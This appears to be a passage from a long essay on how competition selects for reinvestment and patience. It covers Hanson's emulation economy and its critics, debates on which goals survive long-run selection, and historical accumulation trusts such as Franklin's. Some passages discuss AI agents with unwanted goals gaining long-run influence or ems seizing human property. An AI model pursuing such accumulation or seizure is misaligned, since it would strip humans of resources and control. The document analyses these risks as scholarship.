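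Imitation can stop wealth from concentrating even when people copy the heaviest reinvestor. If every firm copied the reinvestment rate of the rival with the most capital, high reinvestment would spread through the economy much faster than that rival could grow. But once all firms reinvested at the same rate and earned the same return, none would grow faster than the others.

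## Hanson's economy of brain emulations (1994 to 2016)

An owner that can copy itself spreads its habits without passing them to rivals, because each copy belongs to the same lineage. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) analyzed the economics of a world in which people could copy themselves.

An *emulation* is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each small part turns inputs into outputs, and run the whole model on a computer. They wouldn't need to know how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding it. Hanson called an emulation an "upload" in his essay and an "em" in his later work. He assumed that uploads would arrive before anyone could write software as capable as a human mind, so employers would still want human-like workers.

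### Copies made on borrowed money

A child takes about two decades to become a worker, but a new upload is an adult who already knows a trade. The number of uploads can therefore grow as fast as factories can build hardware for them, if someone pays.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more copies of her exist. A copy would start without her job, her spouse or her possessions. She agrees to be copied if she expects the copy's wages to support a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can even start in debt for its own hardware.

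Suppose contract lawyers earn £100,000 a year, the hardware for each copy costs £200,000 and lenders charge 20 percent interest. One lawyer thinks life is worth living on £30,000. Ignoring running costs and loan repayment, a new copy of her pays £40,000 in interest and keeps £60,000, so she keeps making copies until competition among them lowers the wage to £70,000. If a second lawyer is content with £20,000, he copies himself until the wage is £60,000, which leaves her copies with less than the £30,000 she wanted. Even if most lawyers refused to copy themselves, they would still lose their jobs. Hanson's argument requires only a few willing copiers, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

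Hanson expected people willing to work for subsistence wages to soon outnumber everyone else. He accepted that few productive people today would work for so little, so wages would stop falling well above subsistence if people's values stayed as they are. Lenders would speed up the shift in values by favoring capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because they are the most likely to repay. Firms in Alchian's argument disappear after making losses, whereas Hanson's lenders can prevent an unpromising line of copies from starting at all. To discourage default, they could lend to a whole family of copies at once, or refuse to lend to any member of a family in which one copy had deliberately defaulted.

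### What selection favours

Hanson expected selection to favour values that give a *copy lineage*, meaning an upload and all its copies, the highest long-term financial return on its investments. These investments include new copies, new skills and leisure. A lineage that is too reluctant to copy itself passes up good investments and loses share of both wealth and population. If a lineage copies itself for company, its population grows faster at first, but many of the copies don't earn back their cost, so it eventually falls behind in population as well as wealth.

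Suppose three lineages start with equal wealth and reinvest everything they earn. The careful lineage keeps half its capital in copies and half in other investments, and earns 20 percent a year. The reckless lineage puts everything into copies and earns only 10 percent, because many of them barely cover their running costs. The shy lineage makes no copies and earns 15 percent on other investments. The reckless lineage starts with twice as many copies as the careful one, but the two are equally numerous after seven years, and after 30 years the careful lineage has ten times as many members. After 60 years the shy lineage has a twentieth of the careful lineage's wealth.

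Hanson drew on Hansson and Stuart's work, in which the farming family with the most capital did not raise the most children. He argued that uploads, by contrast, can buy offspring directly, so the lineage whose wealth grows fastest can also become the most numerous. He did not build a formal model, so he gave no estimate of how long this would take.

Consumption that doesn't raise productivity, which Hanson called "frills", would disappear. But uploads would not become as poor as possible, because a day off that makes the rest of the week more productive is an investment. A successful lineage would reinvest everything beyond what its members need to work well.

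### Death and risk

Hanson also expected selection to change attitudes to death, by favouring uploads who see the end of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Suppose a new copy has a 10 percent chance of earning 15 times what it cost, and otherwise runs out of money and loses its hardware. Many people would refuse to create a copy with those prospects. But a lineage that makes 1,000 such copies gets back 1.5 times its outlay on average and, if their fortunes are independent, would lose money less than once in a thousand attempts.

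In a footnote, Hanson suggested that selection favours lineages that are roughly risk-neutral over the long term and value wealth in proportion to its amount, until they own nearly everything. To him, this seemed to imply a roughly logarithmic attitude to returns in short, independent periods, which would make these lineages bet like Kelly's gambler.

The step from one to the other depends on the ceiling. A lineage that values wealth in proportion to its amount would stake everything on every 60/40 bet if there were no ceiling. The ceiling means that fortunes larger than the world's total wealth add nothing. A lineage that starts with a millionth of a fixed total and stakes everything each round needs 20 wins in a row, a chance of about 1 in 27,000. At the Kelly stake, it needs about 690 rounds on average but is virtually certain to get there eventually. A lineage that can wait long enough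 should therefore choose the Kelly stake.

Three years later, in his mailing-list post on evolved preferences, Hanson predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", unlike the impatient and optimistic young men of science fiction. In *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), a reply posted the same day, he thought the same analysis applied to clones, immortals and beings that design their offspring. It applies to designed offspring only if their designers can make them keep the same values. He also expected such beings to grow as fast as possible, and soon applied this prediction to space colonists.

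Selection among ideas that spread from mind to mind would favor less patience than selection among genes. If an idea has a 10 percent chance of being in the mind of the future person who benefits from a sacrifice, the benefit has to be ten times the sacrifice, compared with twice for the genes in Rogers's model.

### Humans as lenders and owners

Ordinary humans in this economy lose most of their wages but keep their property. Hanson argued that almost everyone could still become richer, because total wealth rises. For this to happen, people would need to own a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and uploads would need to spend a large enough part of their wages on repaying those loans.

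Borrowing also allows a lineage to become numerous without becoming rich. In the contract-law example, lenders receive £40,000 of the final £70,000 wage. A lineage of a million copies could owe them £200 billion and own nothing. Lenders fill the workforce with copies of the best borrowers, but a lineage becomes rich only if it saves enough to own its hardware or other assets.

In Hanson's scenario, people who own nothing but their ability to work would fare badly. He advised them to save more and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other assets. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax uploads rather than ban them, and use the money to compensate those who lost out. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also wrote that humans who didn't want to become highly copied uploads, even those who prospered,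 should expect their descendants to be "a declining fraction of total wealth and population".

### *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016) turned the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*. He expected ems to arrive within roughly a century and thought the em era might last only a year or two. A typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human brain, so it would experience each of those years as about a thousand years.

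The book's *Introduction* suggests that the economy might double every month or so, mainly because the em population grows and only secondarily because of innovation. Hanson based the estimate partly on 3D printers, some of which can make about half of their own parts in three days. Even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also extrapolated from history: if the em era speeds up growth by about as much as farming and industry did, the economy will double in between a week and a month. *Brain emulation economies* (2015), an article in Angle Journal, adds that abundant labour raises the return on capital. Premise 3 is false today because scarce labour holds that return down, which it would no longer do in an em economy.

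Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities by the time firms had scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Wages would make up a larger share of world income than they do today, but ems would spend much of their wages on hardware, power and cooling, so that money would go to the owners of those things. *Variations*, a later chapter, adds that wages keep falling as computing gets cheaper, so the em population, weighted by speed, grows faster than the economy.

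The copy lineage of 1994 becomes a *clan*, all the copies of one human. The 1,000 most productive clans earn most wages. Clans raise money together, are legally liable for what their members do and buy into the firms where those members work. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families, so members would find it easier to share gains and losses than the gamblers in the earlier pool did.

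Over the em era, the top clans slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital. Hanson attributes this to further adjustments to em minds, random drift in capital per clan, and better knowledge of which clans suit which jobs. He does not include differences in reinvestment among these causes, though he uses them to explain the gap between ems and humans.

### Are humans really the impatient ones?

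In a passage from the book, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson expects human wealth to grow rapidly but eventually become a small fraction of total wealth. He argues that humans choose worse investments than ems and spend a larger fraction of their investment income because they are more impatient.

The difference in speed makes the second reason doubtful. If wealth doubles every month, £1 grows to about £4,100 in a year. An em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences each month as 83 years, so its return is only about 0.8 percent per subjective year. If it discounts the future by 1 percent per subjective year, it will spend its capital. A human who discounts by 10 percent per calendar year and has $\gamma = 1$ will reinvest nearly 99 percent of the return. To reinvest as much, the em would need a discount rate of 0.01 percent per subjective year. Selection might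 eventually produce such ems, but the first people firms scan are unlikely to be that patient. Hanson noted in 1994 that interest rates would seem low to fast uploads and could tempt slower owners to save.

Humans might still spend heavily because they don't want to wait for their coming wealth. With $\gamma = 3$, the same human would reinvest only a third of the return. But spending on that scale would be hard to keep up. Suppose ems reinvest 95 percent of their returns and humans 50 percent, the rates for software and humans in the running example. If ems start with 1 percent of all wealth and double their wealth every month, humans would own 66 percent after one year and less than 4 percent after two. A person who started with £1 million would have to spend £12,000 a day at first to consume half their income, and nearly £1 million a day by the end of the year.

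Bad investments alone would reduce the human share of wealth more slowly. If humans reinvested as much as ems but their portfolios grew 10 percent more slowly, they would still own about 95 percent of all wealth after two years. Hanson later remarked in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the human fraction of income falls slowly, which fits this case better.

Ems can also choose to live slowly. In *Book Review*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in which running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year. An em with $10 in a bond that pays 1 percent earns 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of that speed indefinitely and experience about a week every 20 years. An em that owns assets can therefore reinvest far more of a given income by slowing down, although Alexander points out that a war among faster minds could destroy it before it noticed.

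### Caplan: humans would own the ems

Caplan, Hanson's colleague, denied that ems would own anything. He argued on Econlib in 2016 that employers would copy humble workaholics who were content to serve. Humans would own these ems and so keep all the wealth, however impatient or incompetent the humans were. In a later Econlib post, he compared the human owners to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling cars. If Caplan is right, reinvestment would still determine which humans grew richest, but humans would still hold all the wealth.

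Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and he asked for studies that showed otherwise. By his count, this disagreement made up half of the 12 substantive objections Caplan raised after checking five randomly chosen pages of the book. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, another post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson added that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Caplan answered that the research on this covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked well in fear of execution. He also argued that owners could measure an em's performance accurately, so they would waste fewer punishments.

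The book also gives an argument against widespread slavery that doesn't depend on motivation. An owner gains little by refusing to pay a worker whose wage barely covers the hardware it runs on. But such low wages also leave ems little to save, so a clan would have to build its fortune early, while wages were still high, or from capital it already owned.

Caplan put the chance of the economy doubling monthly at one in a million at best, even if ems arrive. He argued that zoning, natural resources and countless other bottlenecks would slow growth, and that faster growth would run into them faster. Hanson answered that similar reasoning would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Slower growth would delay any change in wealth shares and make saving less attractive to fast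 minds. At a return of 20 percent a year, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would earn only 0.02 percent per subjective year.

Caplan's most damaging objection concerns premise 4, respect for property. Hanson hoped that ems would treat humans as we treat retirees, whom we don't rob, partly because robbing them would threaten institutions that everyone uses. But ems live through many generations in one calendar year. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, Caplan calculated, the chance is about 40 percent a year. That figure implies roughly 100 generations. If generations last 25 years and ems run at 1,000 times human speed, there would be 40 generations a year and an 18 percent chance of seizure, which is still far too high for a secure retirement. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would follow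 the em era. The risk applies mainly if ems are as human as Hanson believes. Caplan thought that docile ems would pose no serious threat, and he repeated this in an Econlib summary of his position.

### Alexander: selection would remove what is human

Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics but thought competition would go further. He imagined a battery company that replaces its workers, then its inventor and then its chief executive with software, each time for a higher profit. Banks run by software replace its human shareholders, and the company sells its batteries to makers of trucks that carry raw materials to other companies. Eventually the economy grows without benefiting any person. Alexander called this the "Ascended Economy", an idea he took from his reading of the writer Nick Land, and he saw Hanson's world as an early stage of it.

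Employers could adjust em minds, giving ems the equivalent of permanent stimulants or controlling the parts of the brain that produce reward, until the ems had no leisure and didn't want any.

Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em* answered that most human traits persist because they are useful. Breaks raise output even among motivated workers, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. An employer who removed these traits would get a worse worker. Hanson also pointed out that Alexander, a busy psychiatrist who writes long essays in his spare time, was the kind of person an em economy would copy.

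Both expected selection to remove whatever is unprofitable, but they disagreed about how much of human life that includes. Hanson's answer is fairly convincing for his early em era, in which nobody understands brains well enough to change them much. It is weaker for later periods, when engineers might alter ems to get the benefits of a break without taking one, and he offered no assurances about the long term.

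Alexander also doubted that ems would arrive before other human-level AI, since engineers usually build new technology without copying biology. Hanson had expected research on other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. So far the evidence favours Alexander, because software that doesn't copy any particular brain already does much skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain.

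### Which steps need a human brain

In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson separated the conclusions that hold for any robots from those that require emulations. If factories can make machines that replace most workers, and one trained machine can be copied millions of times, then the working population explodes, wages fall and humans have to live on capital, whether or not the machines are emulations. Only emulations would have personalities, friendships and memories of a human life.

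| Step | Why it might hold for ems | Would it hold for other software agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall to running costs | A few willing copiers undercut everyone else | Yes, and further if the software needs no minimum standard of living |
| Lenders choose who multiplies | Ems can borrow, and will work to repay | Only if software can borrow; otherwise its owners choose |
| A lineage keeps its values | Copies are exact, and brains are hard to redesign | Yes for exact copies, but not if developers retrain each version |
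| Some leisure survives | Human brains work better with rest | Probably not |
| Human property is safe | Ems share institutions and social ties with humans | Shared institutions might still protect it |

Human brains matter most to the last two steps. Software that needs no rest could reinvest more of its income than any em, and no memory of being human would make it hesitate to take human property. But ems also have their own wishes about saving, children and death, and selection acts on those wishes. A program with no wishes of its own reinvests as much as its owner or instructions require, so selection would act on the owner and instructions instead.

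## Which goals survive when everyone must reinvest (1998 to 2013)

Owners, and the people who write a program's instructions, differ in their ultimate goals as well as in how much they reinvest. One may accumulate money to help others later, another to enjoy it later, and a third because growth is all they want. If competition removes everyone who reinvests less than the maximum, it might also remove every goal except growth. Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took this danger seriously, while the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano thought that many other goals could survive.

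### Colonists at an open frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out which colonists would be at the front of a wave spreading from star to star. The colonists send out "seeds", each able to start a new colony. A seed that lands at an "oasis", such as a star with useful resources, grows until the colony can launch its own seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps them.

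Let $x$ be the distance a seed flies, $v$ its speed and $T$ the time from one landing to the next. The colony then has $T - x/v$ years to build up resources $R$. If each seed costs $C$ and a colony must launch $A$ seeds for one to survive the flight, the average number of successors is

$$G = \frac{R(T - x/v)}{C\,A}$$

Colonists at the leading edge maximize their average speed, $x/T$, while keeping $G$ at 1 or more. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and two survive. It could have launched sooner or aimed further and still left one successor, and colonists who did so would pull ahead. So at a stable leading edge, only one seed from each colony survives on average.

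Colonists who spend resources on luxuries spread more slowly. Suppose each colony grows for 80 years and then sends seeds 10 light years at half the speed of light, so that the colonization wave advances 10 light years a century. Shortly before launch, a colony's resources double every ten years. A second group spends half its resources on comfort and art, so it must wait ten more years to send the same number of seeds. After 10,000 years it has travelled 909 light years and its rivals 1,000, and it finds the best oases taken.

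Hanson also found that selection would make colonists infinitely patient about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave. They would value a colony only for its position relative to the front, so a gain in position a million years from now would be worth as much to them as the same gain today. Colonists who fell behind would abandon their oases to chase the front if they kept their ancestors' preferences. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

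He returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about life a million years from now. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that its assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants. The outcome depends on whether those descendants coordinate before they scatter. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, later and richer expeditions can overrun colonists who break the rules, but once that growth slows, nobody can catch the colonists at the frontier.

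The 2008 chapter also describes a large exception to the wildfire, in which a few colonists could stay at each oasis and give up on the race. Hanson assumed that capturing a developed oasis takes more resources than it is worth, so they could hold it indefinitely. In the example above, a colony that leaves a thousandth of its capital behind needs about five extra days to replace it, and after 10,000 years its descendants trail by a seventh of a light year. Competition therefore selects only weakly against leaving some colonists behind, and Hanson thought the habits of those who stayed could be somewhat arbitrary. Most of the settled volume lies far behind the front, so goals that barely affect the race could determine what happens there.

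### Bostrom's fear of a world without enjoyment

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described two ways in which competition could destroy what people value even as technology improved and wealth grew. In the first, uploaded minds hire specialized software to handle their arithmetic, then their conversations, and finally their personal decisions. Uploads who keep doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals, and eventually the economy may contain no conscious beings. In the second, workers are still conscious, but constant drudgery has replaced art, friendship and play.

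Bostrom wanted to undermine the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good, without claiming that either outcome would happen. For example, displays that take a lot of effort, such as music and dancing, may have helped our ancestors prove their fitness, but a future employer could use an auditor instead.

Bostrom distinguished two ways for agents who enjoy life to lose. They can run out of resources and die out, or they can keep growing while their share of wealth shrinks, as humans do in the running example. He considered even the second a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgement is much harsher than one based on how well off the losers are, and it assumes the winners' lives have little value.

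Bostrom also asked why the market wouldn't take care of the problem. People who value enjoyment can invest now and spend later, and governments today see no special need to tax investment to encourage consumption. He gave three reasons for doubt:

- The more productive agents might seize the others' property.
- Agents who value enjoyment might change their minds, or have descendants who don't share their values.
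- Everyone might want such agents to exist in the far future but leave others to pay for it.

Bostrom's remedy was to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental work and subsidizing minds that enjoy life. One country couldn't do this alone for long. If the policy cut its growth from 10 to 9 percent a year, it would shrink tenfold relative to its rivals in 230 years. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain such a policy. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance, and in *What is a singleton?* (2006) he noted that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

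### Accumulate first, spend later

In 2013 Christiano argued that natural selection does little to favour selfish goals, or any other particular goals. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will first acquire and defend resources, just as a rival does, because otherwise the rival could take over everything. On this view, selection favours patience. Preferences about the far future, whatever they are, gain influence at the expense of those about the near future.

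Suppose an owner plans to spend everything at a date $T$, and let $V(W_T)$ be the value the owner places on having wealth $W_T$ at that date. If more wealth is always better and there is no risk, the best policy is to make $W_T$ as large as possible, whatever the form of $V$. So the owner's goal affects only what happens after $T$.

Christiano gave two reasons why evolution hasn't worked this way so far. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant aim, so they needed drives that lead directly to survival and reproduction. Humans plan somewhat better but can't pass on their values intact, because their children form their own. Machines might be able to plan far ahead and pass on their values unchanged.

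Christiano also expected a more altruistic future, because people's wishes for the distant future seemed to him more generous than their wishes for next week. This step is much weaker, because religious and political fanatics also care about the distant future, and patience alone gives a kind person no advantage over them.

Risk weakens the neutrality too. An altruist who thinks two million happy lives are exactly twice as good as one million is risk-neutral, while someone saving for one monument becomes cautious once they can afford it. When everyone faces the same risks, both will probably lose share to an owner who bets like Kelly's gambler.

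Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, later restated the idea for competition between humans and AI. He assumed that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that gains about as much influence, to use as they like. He granted that an AI might still have a one-time advantage if it cared more about the long term. Suppose AI agents own 1 percent of wealth and save all of it for the distant future, while humans save only a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI agents then hold about 9 percent of the wealth saved for that future, and that share stays constant if both groups invest equally well from then on.

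Wei Dai replied to Christiano in the essay's comments that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the future's potential value. Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano had a related worry, that people would hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

### An altruist, a hedonist and a pure expander

Suppose three equally rich owners can each earn a return that starts at 20 percent a year, drops by one percentage point every ten years and reaches zero after 200 years. The altruist wants as many happy lives as possible, the hedonist wants as much pleasure for itself as possible, and neither cares when the lives or pleasure come. The expander just wants to control more resources. All three reinvest everything for 200 years, and their wealth grows about 1.3 billion-fold. In year 201 the altruist starts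 building homes, the hedonist builds itself a palace, and the expander launches ships to stars that will return less than the trip costs.

Until then, an auditor with full access to their accounts couldn't tell them apart, and selection couldn't favour one over another. According to *On Evolved Values*, a post on Hanson's blog, selected beliefs and values need only produce roughly the same behaviour as wanting many descendants, and only in the environments where selection took place.

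Owners who start spending earlier do worse, though how much worse depends on how they do it:

| Policy | Wealth after 200 years, relative to the expander's |
|---|---|
| Spend 1% of returns throughout | 81% |
| Spend 10% of returns throughout | 12% |
| Spend 50% of returns throughout | 0.003% |
| Reinvest everything for 150 years, then spend all returns | 22% |
| Reinvest everything for 100 years, then spend all returns | 0.4% |

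An altruist who can't bear to watch people suffer for two centuries might reasonably choose the first row. The altruist can afford to spend a little here only because growth eventually stops. If the return stayed at 20 percent forever, spending even 1 percent of it would eventually reduce the altruist's share to nothing.

### Whether the time to spend ever comes

Permanent growth creates a worse problem for the altruist. An owner who values wealth in proportion to its amount should wait another year before spending whenever the return exceeds its discount rate plus the yearly chance of losing everything. With no discounting and a 1 percent risk of loss, the altruist in the example waits until the return falls to 1 percent, which takes 190 years. In an AK economy where the return stays at 20 percent, it never spends anything. The altruist keeps its goal but is in practice another expander,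 because nobody benefits from its wealth.

Physical limits on expansion would eventually end the need to postpone other goals. Shulman used these limits in 2012 to answer the frontier version of the problem. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin colonizing at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to create happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, then use their resources to create happy lives.

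They need only add an instruction to do so to each probe. Shulman estimates that this might increase the data a probe carries by one part in a billion and slow its travel by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the random differences caused by dust and the spacing of stars. Over an unlimited distance, even this small gap would let the faster civilization eventually surround the slower one. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so neither can travel far enough for the difference to matter.

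Shulman's figure covers the burden of carrying an instruction, but not the speed that Locusts might gain by burning resources the Eudaimonians would rather keep. If burning whole galaxies made Locusts 1 percent faster, they could make up a ten-light-year head start within about 1,000 light years. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources too, as long as this increased the total they could eventually use, and to stop as unclaimed galaxies ran out. This is a good answer if extreme waste adds little speed, but nobody knows how much it would add.

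The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers such locusts the hardest case for anyone who hopes to match every rival's strategy. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (Carlsmith, 2025) contrasts them with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. An altruist and that AI could agree to stop burning galaxies, since both want something left at the end. Locusts value the race itself, so the altruist has nothing to offer them. Carlsmith admits that choosing a rival with exactly these values is a little like cheating, because actual competition may never produce one.

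### Planning ahead and staying the same

For selection to be neutral between goals, owners must also plan as well as Christiano's argument assumes, and so far they don't. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson agreed that our descendants will probably take much longer views. But he complained that people who claim to take long views today spend their time debating what they want and pay little attention to the competition that will limit what they get. An altruist who does this doesn't behave like the expander and will lose to it.

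Even an altruist who plans well has to remain an altruist for 200 years. Shulman pointed out that computers can compare copies and correct errors, which makes accidental changes far rarer than mutations in animals. Bostrom agreed about copying errors but thought learning, growth and new combinations of mental software could still change what an agent wants. If 1 percent of an altruist's successors in each generation come to value growth for its own sake, and none change back, 37 percent are still altruists after 100 generations and 0.7 percent after 500, even if both groups grow equally fast.

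Preventing such changes costs something, and Carlsmith noted that agents who don't mind what their successors want can avoid the expense. If checking successors used up 1 percent of returns, the altruist would end up with 81 percent of the expander's wealth, as in the first row of the table. That loss is tolerable over 200 years of falling returns, but not if the competition never ends.

People may also choose which goals get passed on. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the claim that competition will produce selfish AI, argues that buyers and developers can select for docility even in a ruthless market. It accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

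Human organizations preserve their goals less reliably than software might. Christiano gave the example of a foundation that can expand its influence only by hiring staff. Each new employee brings their own values, so over generations the foundation's aims drift back towards those of the people it can hire.

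## Why patient institutions do not already own most wealth (2018)

A foundation that kept to its founder's aims and reinvested everything should have had time to become enormous. If it starts with a millionth of all wealth and its holdings grow 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it owns half of the total after about 460 years. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, note that before the Industrial Revolution capital at times returned 5 percent while economies hardly grew. With a gap of 5 points, reaching half takes only about 280 years. Churches and universities have lasted longer than that, and none owns close to half of the world's wealth.

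In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked, "Why don't today's alliances save more?" Nations, religions, firms and families have long competed to shape the future, and any of them that took a long view could have bought influence cheaply by investing at returns well above the growth rate. Individuals have short lives and can't control their heirs, but this should matter much less to a church or a nation.

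Hanson offered three explanations. Genes may still set how far ahead cultures look, so that institutions share the discounting that Rogers derived from sexual reproduction. People may be so bad at long-term planning, and so inclined to steal, that cultures learned not to trust them with large reserves. Or cultures may learn slowly, and have not yet found a reliable way to let managers hold assets for the distant future. As evidence of poor planning, Hanson cited projects that cost over a billion dollars each. They take up 8 percent of world output, and most run late, go over budget and aren't worth their cost. He leaned towards slow learning, because cultures seem to invest for the long run in a few areas, such as winning converts.

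### Franklin's 200-year trusts

Benjamin Franklin came close to testing how much wealth a patient institution could accumulate. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend at 5 percent to young married craftsmen who had served an apprenticeship. After 100 years each fund should have reached £131,000. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, by which time it should have grown to £4,061,000.

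Boston's fund did fairly well at first. Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, calculated that it grew by 4.46 percent a year over the first century and reached about $383,000. The growth rate was about half a point lower than Franklin had assumed, which left the fund 40 percent below his forecast. Many of the loans had gone badly. In an 1836 letter reproduced in *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, the fund's treasurer reported that guarantors had repaid all or part of at least 50 of the 91 loans made since 1811. The apprentice system then disappeared, so the fund lost the borrowers Franklin had in mind. By 1922 the money was in policies of a life insurance company.

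Benjamin Franklin's Boston fund held almost $5 million in 1990 and his Philadelphia fund held $2 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) gives their combined value as $6.5 million, against a forecast of $36 million, even though courts had intervened to stop abuse.

Spending and poor returns reduced the Boston fund about equally. The payout that Franklin himself ordered after 100 years cut the final sum by a factor of 4.2, and returns below 5 percent cut it by a factor of about four. Without the payout and with 5 percent returns, the fund would have ended with about $84 million.

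The second century is the more interesting test because the remaining money was supposed to accumulate untouched. It grew by about 4.1 percent a year. The American economy grew by nearly 6 percent a year from 1918 to 2014, before adjusting for inflation, according to Arnott and colleagues. So the fund probably lost share even though it reinvested nearly all its returns, because those returns were too low. At 10 percent a year, roughly what American stocks have returned since 1900, the $102,000 that Boston set aside in 1894 would have grown to more than $1 billion.

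### Thellusson, Holdeen and the law

The merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797 and left most of his estate to accumulate until the last of nine living male descendants had died. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, describes the alarm this caused, including an estimate that £600,000 would grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million. In 1800 Parliament limited such accumulation, usually to 21 years after the donor's death or to an heir's childhood. Several American states copied the law, and a Pennsylvania judge feared that such a trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state".

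The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, but his trust still grew slowly. It held less than £1 million when it ended in 1856, which implies growth of under 0.9 percent a year. Sitkoff points to the fees that trusts pay, especially under court supervision, and to rules that long pushed trustees towards bonds and mortgages.

By the wealth-share equation, a trust that reinvests all its returns and earns only the average rate still gains share as long as other owners consume part of their returns. Sitkoff concludes that the fear of such trusts was misplaced, wrongly reasoning that one would have to outperform all other investments to amass disproportionate wealth. Thellusson's trust failed because it earned far less than the average, and a cheaper, better-invested one might have justified the fear.

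Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, tried again between 1945 and 1955. He set up trusts to last from 500 to 1,000 years, after which the money would go to the state of Pennsylvania. He hoped that funds like these would eventually replace taxation. Each trust would pay out a little more of its income every year, so a 500-year trust would pay out a tenth of its income after 50 years and half after 250. By one estimate the trusts had grown to over $12 million by 1979, when the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in *Trust of Holdeen* that the accumulation was unreasonable and contrary to public policy. By then even his trustees didn't defend the full terms. The income went to a church body that Holdeen had named as his second choice.

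Entails kept land in one family by stopping each heir from selling it, but the heir could spend all the rent, so nothing in an entail made the estate grow. Heirs also found ways out, chiefly a collusive lawsuit called a common recovery that turned entailed land into ordinary property. *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (Cronan, 2023) treats the entail as an early version of a problem that has come back with perpetual "dynasty" trusts. Sitkoff reports that twenty American states had dropped their limits on how long a trust can last, and that roughly $100 billion had moved into those states by 2003. England and Wales repealed the restriction on accumulation in 2009, except for charities.

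### Endowments and foundations

Universities have shown that an institution can invest well for a long time. ThinkAdvisor's *Endowments Had Stable Returns, Boosted Spending in FY25* (2026) covers 657 American endowments worth $944 billion, which earned an average of 7.7 percent a year over ten years. But universities have endowments in order to spend from them, and the *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* found that they spent 4.9 percent of their value in the latest year. At these rates, an endowment reinvests about 36 percent of its returns and grows by 2.8 percent a year before new gifts. Over a century it would grow 16-fold, compared with almost 1,700-fold if it spent nothing.

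Private foundations in the United States have less choice about how much to reinvest because of the federal 5 percent distribution requirement, which Nonprofit Issues mentions in *Court Affirms Trial Court Decision Denying Termination of Charitable Trust*. Tax can also slow growth. In *Whelan Estate*, a charity was due to receive a bequest once it had grown to $100,000. The charity estimated that this would take 30 to 40 years, with an annual 4 percent tax under a 1969 law during that time.

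### The missing billionaires

Families face no minimum payout, yet their fortunes have mostly faded. Haghani and White (2023) calculate in *The Missing Billionaires* that an American family with $5 million in 1900 could have produced about 16 billionaire households by now if it had held American shares and spent at a reasonable rate. They argue that if a quarter of the roughly 4,000 American millionaires in 1900 had $5 million, their descendants should include about 16,000 billionaires (excerpt reprinted in Powell 2023, *The puzzle of the missing billionaires*). In 2022 the United States had just over 700 billionaires, and hardly any of them were descended from the millionaires of 1900.

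The calculation makes generous assumptions. If the 16 households have $1 billion each, it assumes that spending and taxes together took only 2.8 points a year, because a 10 percent return alone would turn $5 million into about $500 billion. It also assumes that returns would have stayed at 10 percent even if thousands of families had saved this heavily, which is premise 3. And a family choosing investments in 1900 didn't know that America would do so well; one that chose Russian government bonds lost everything after the revolution.

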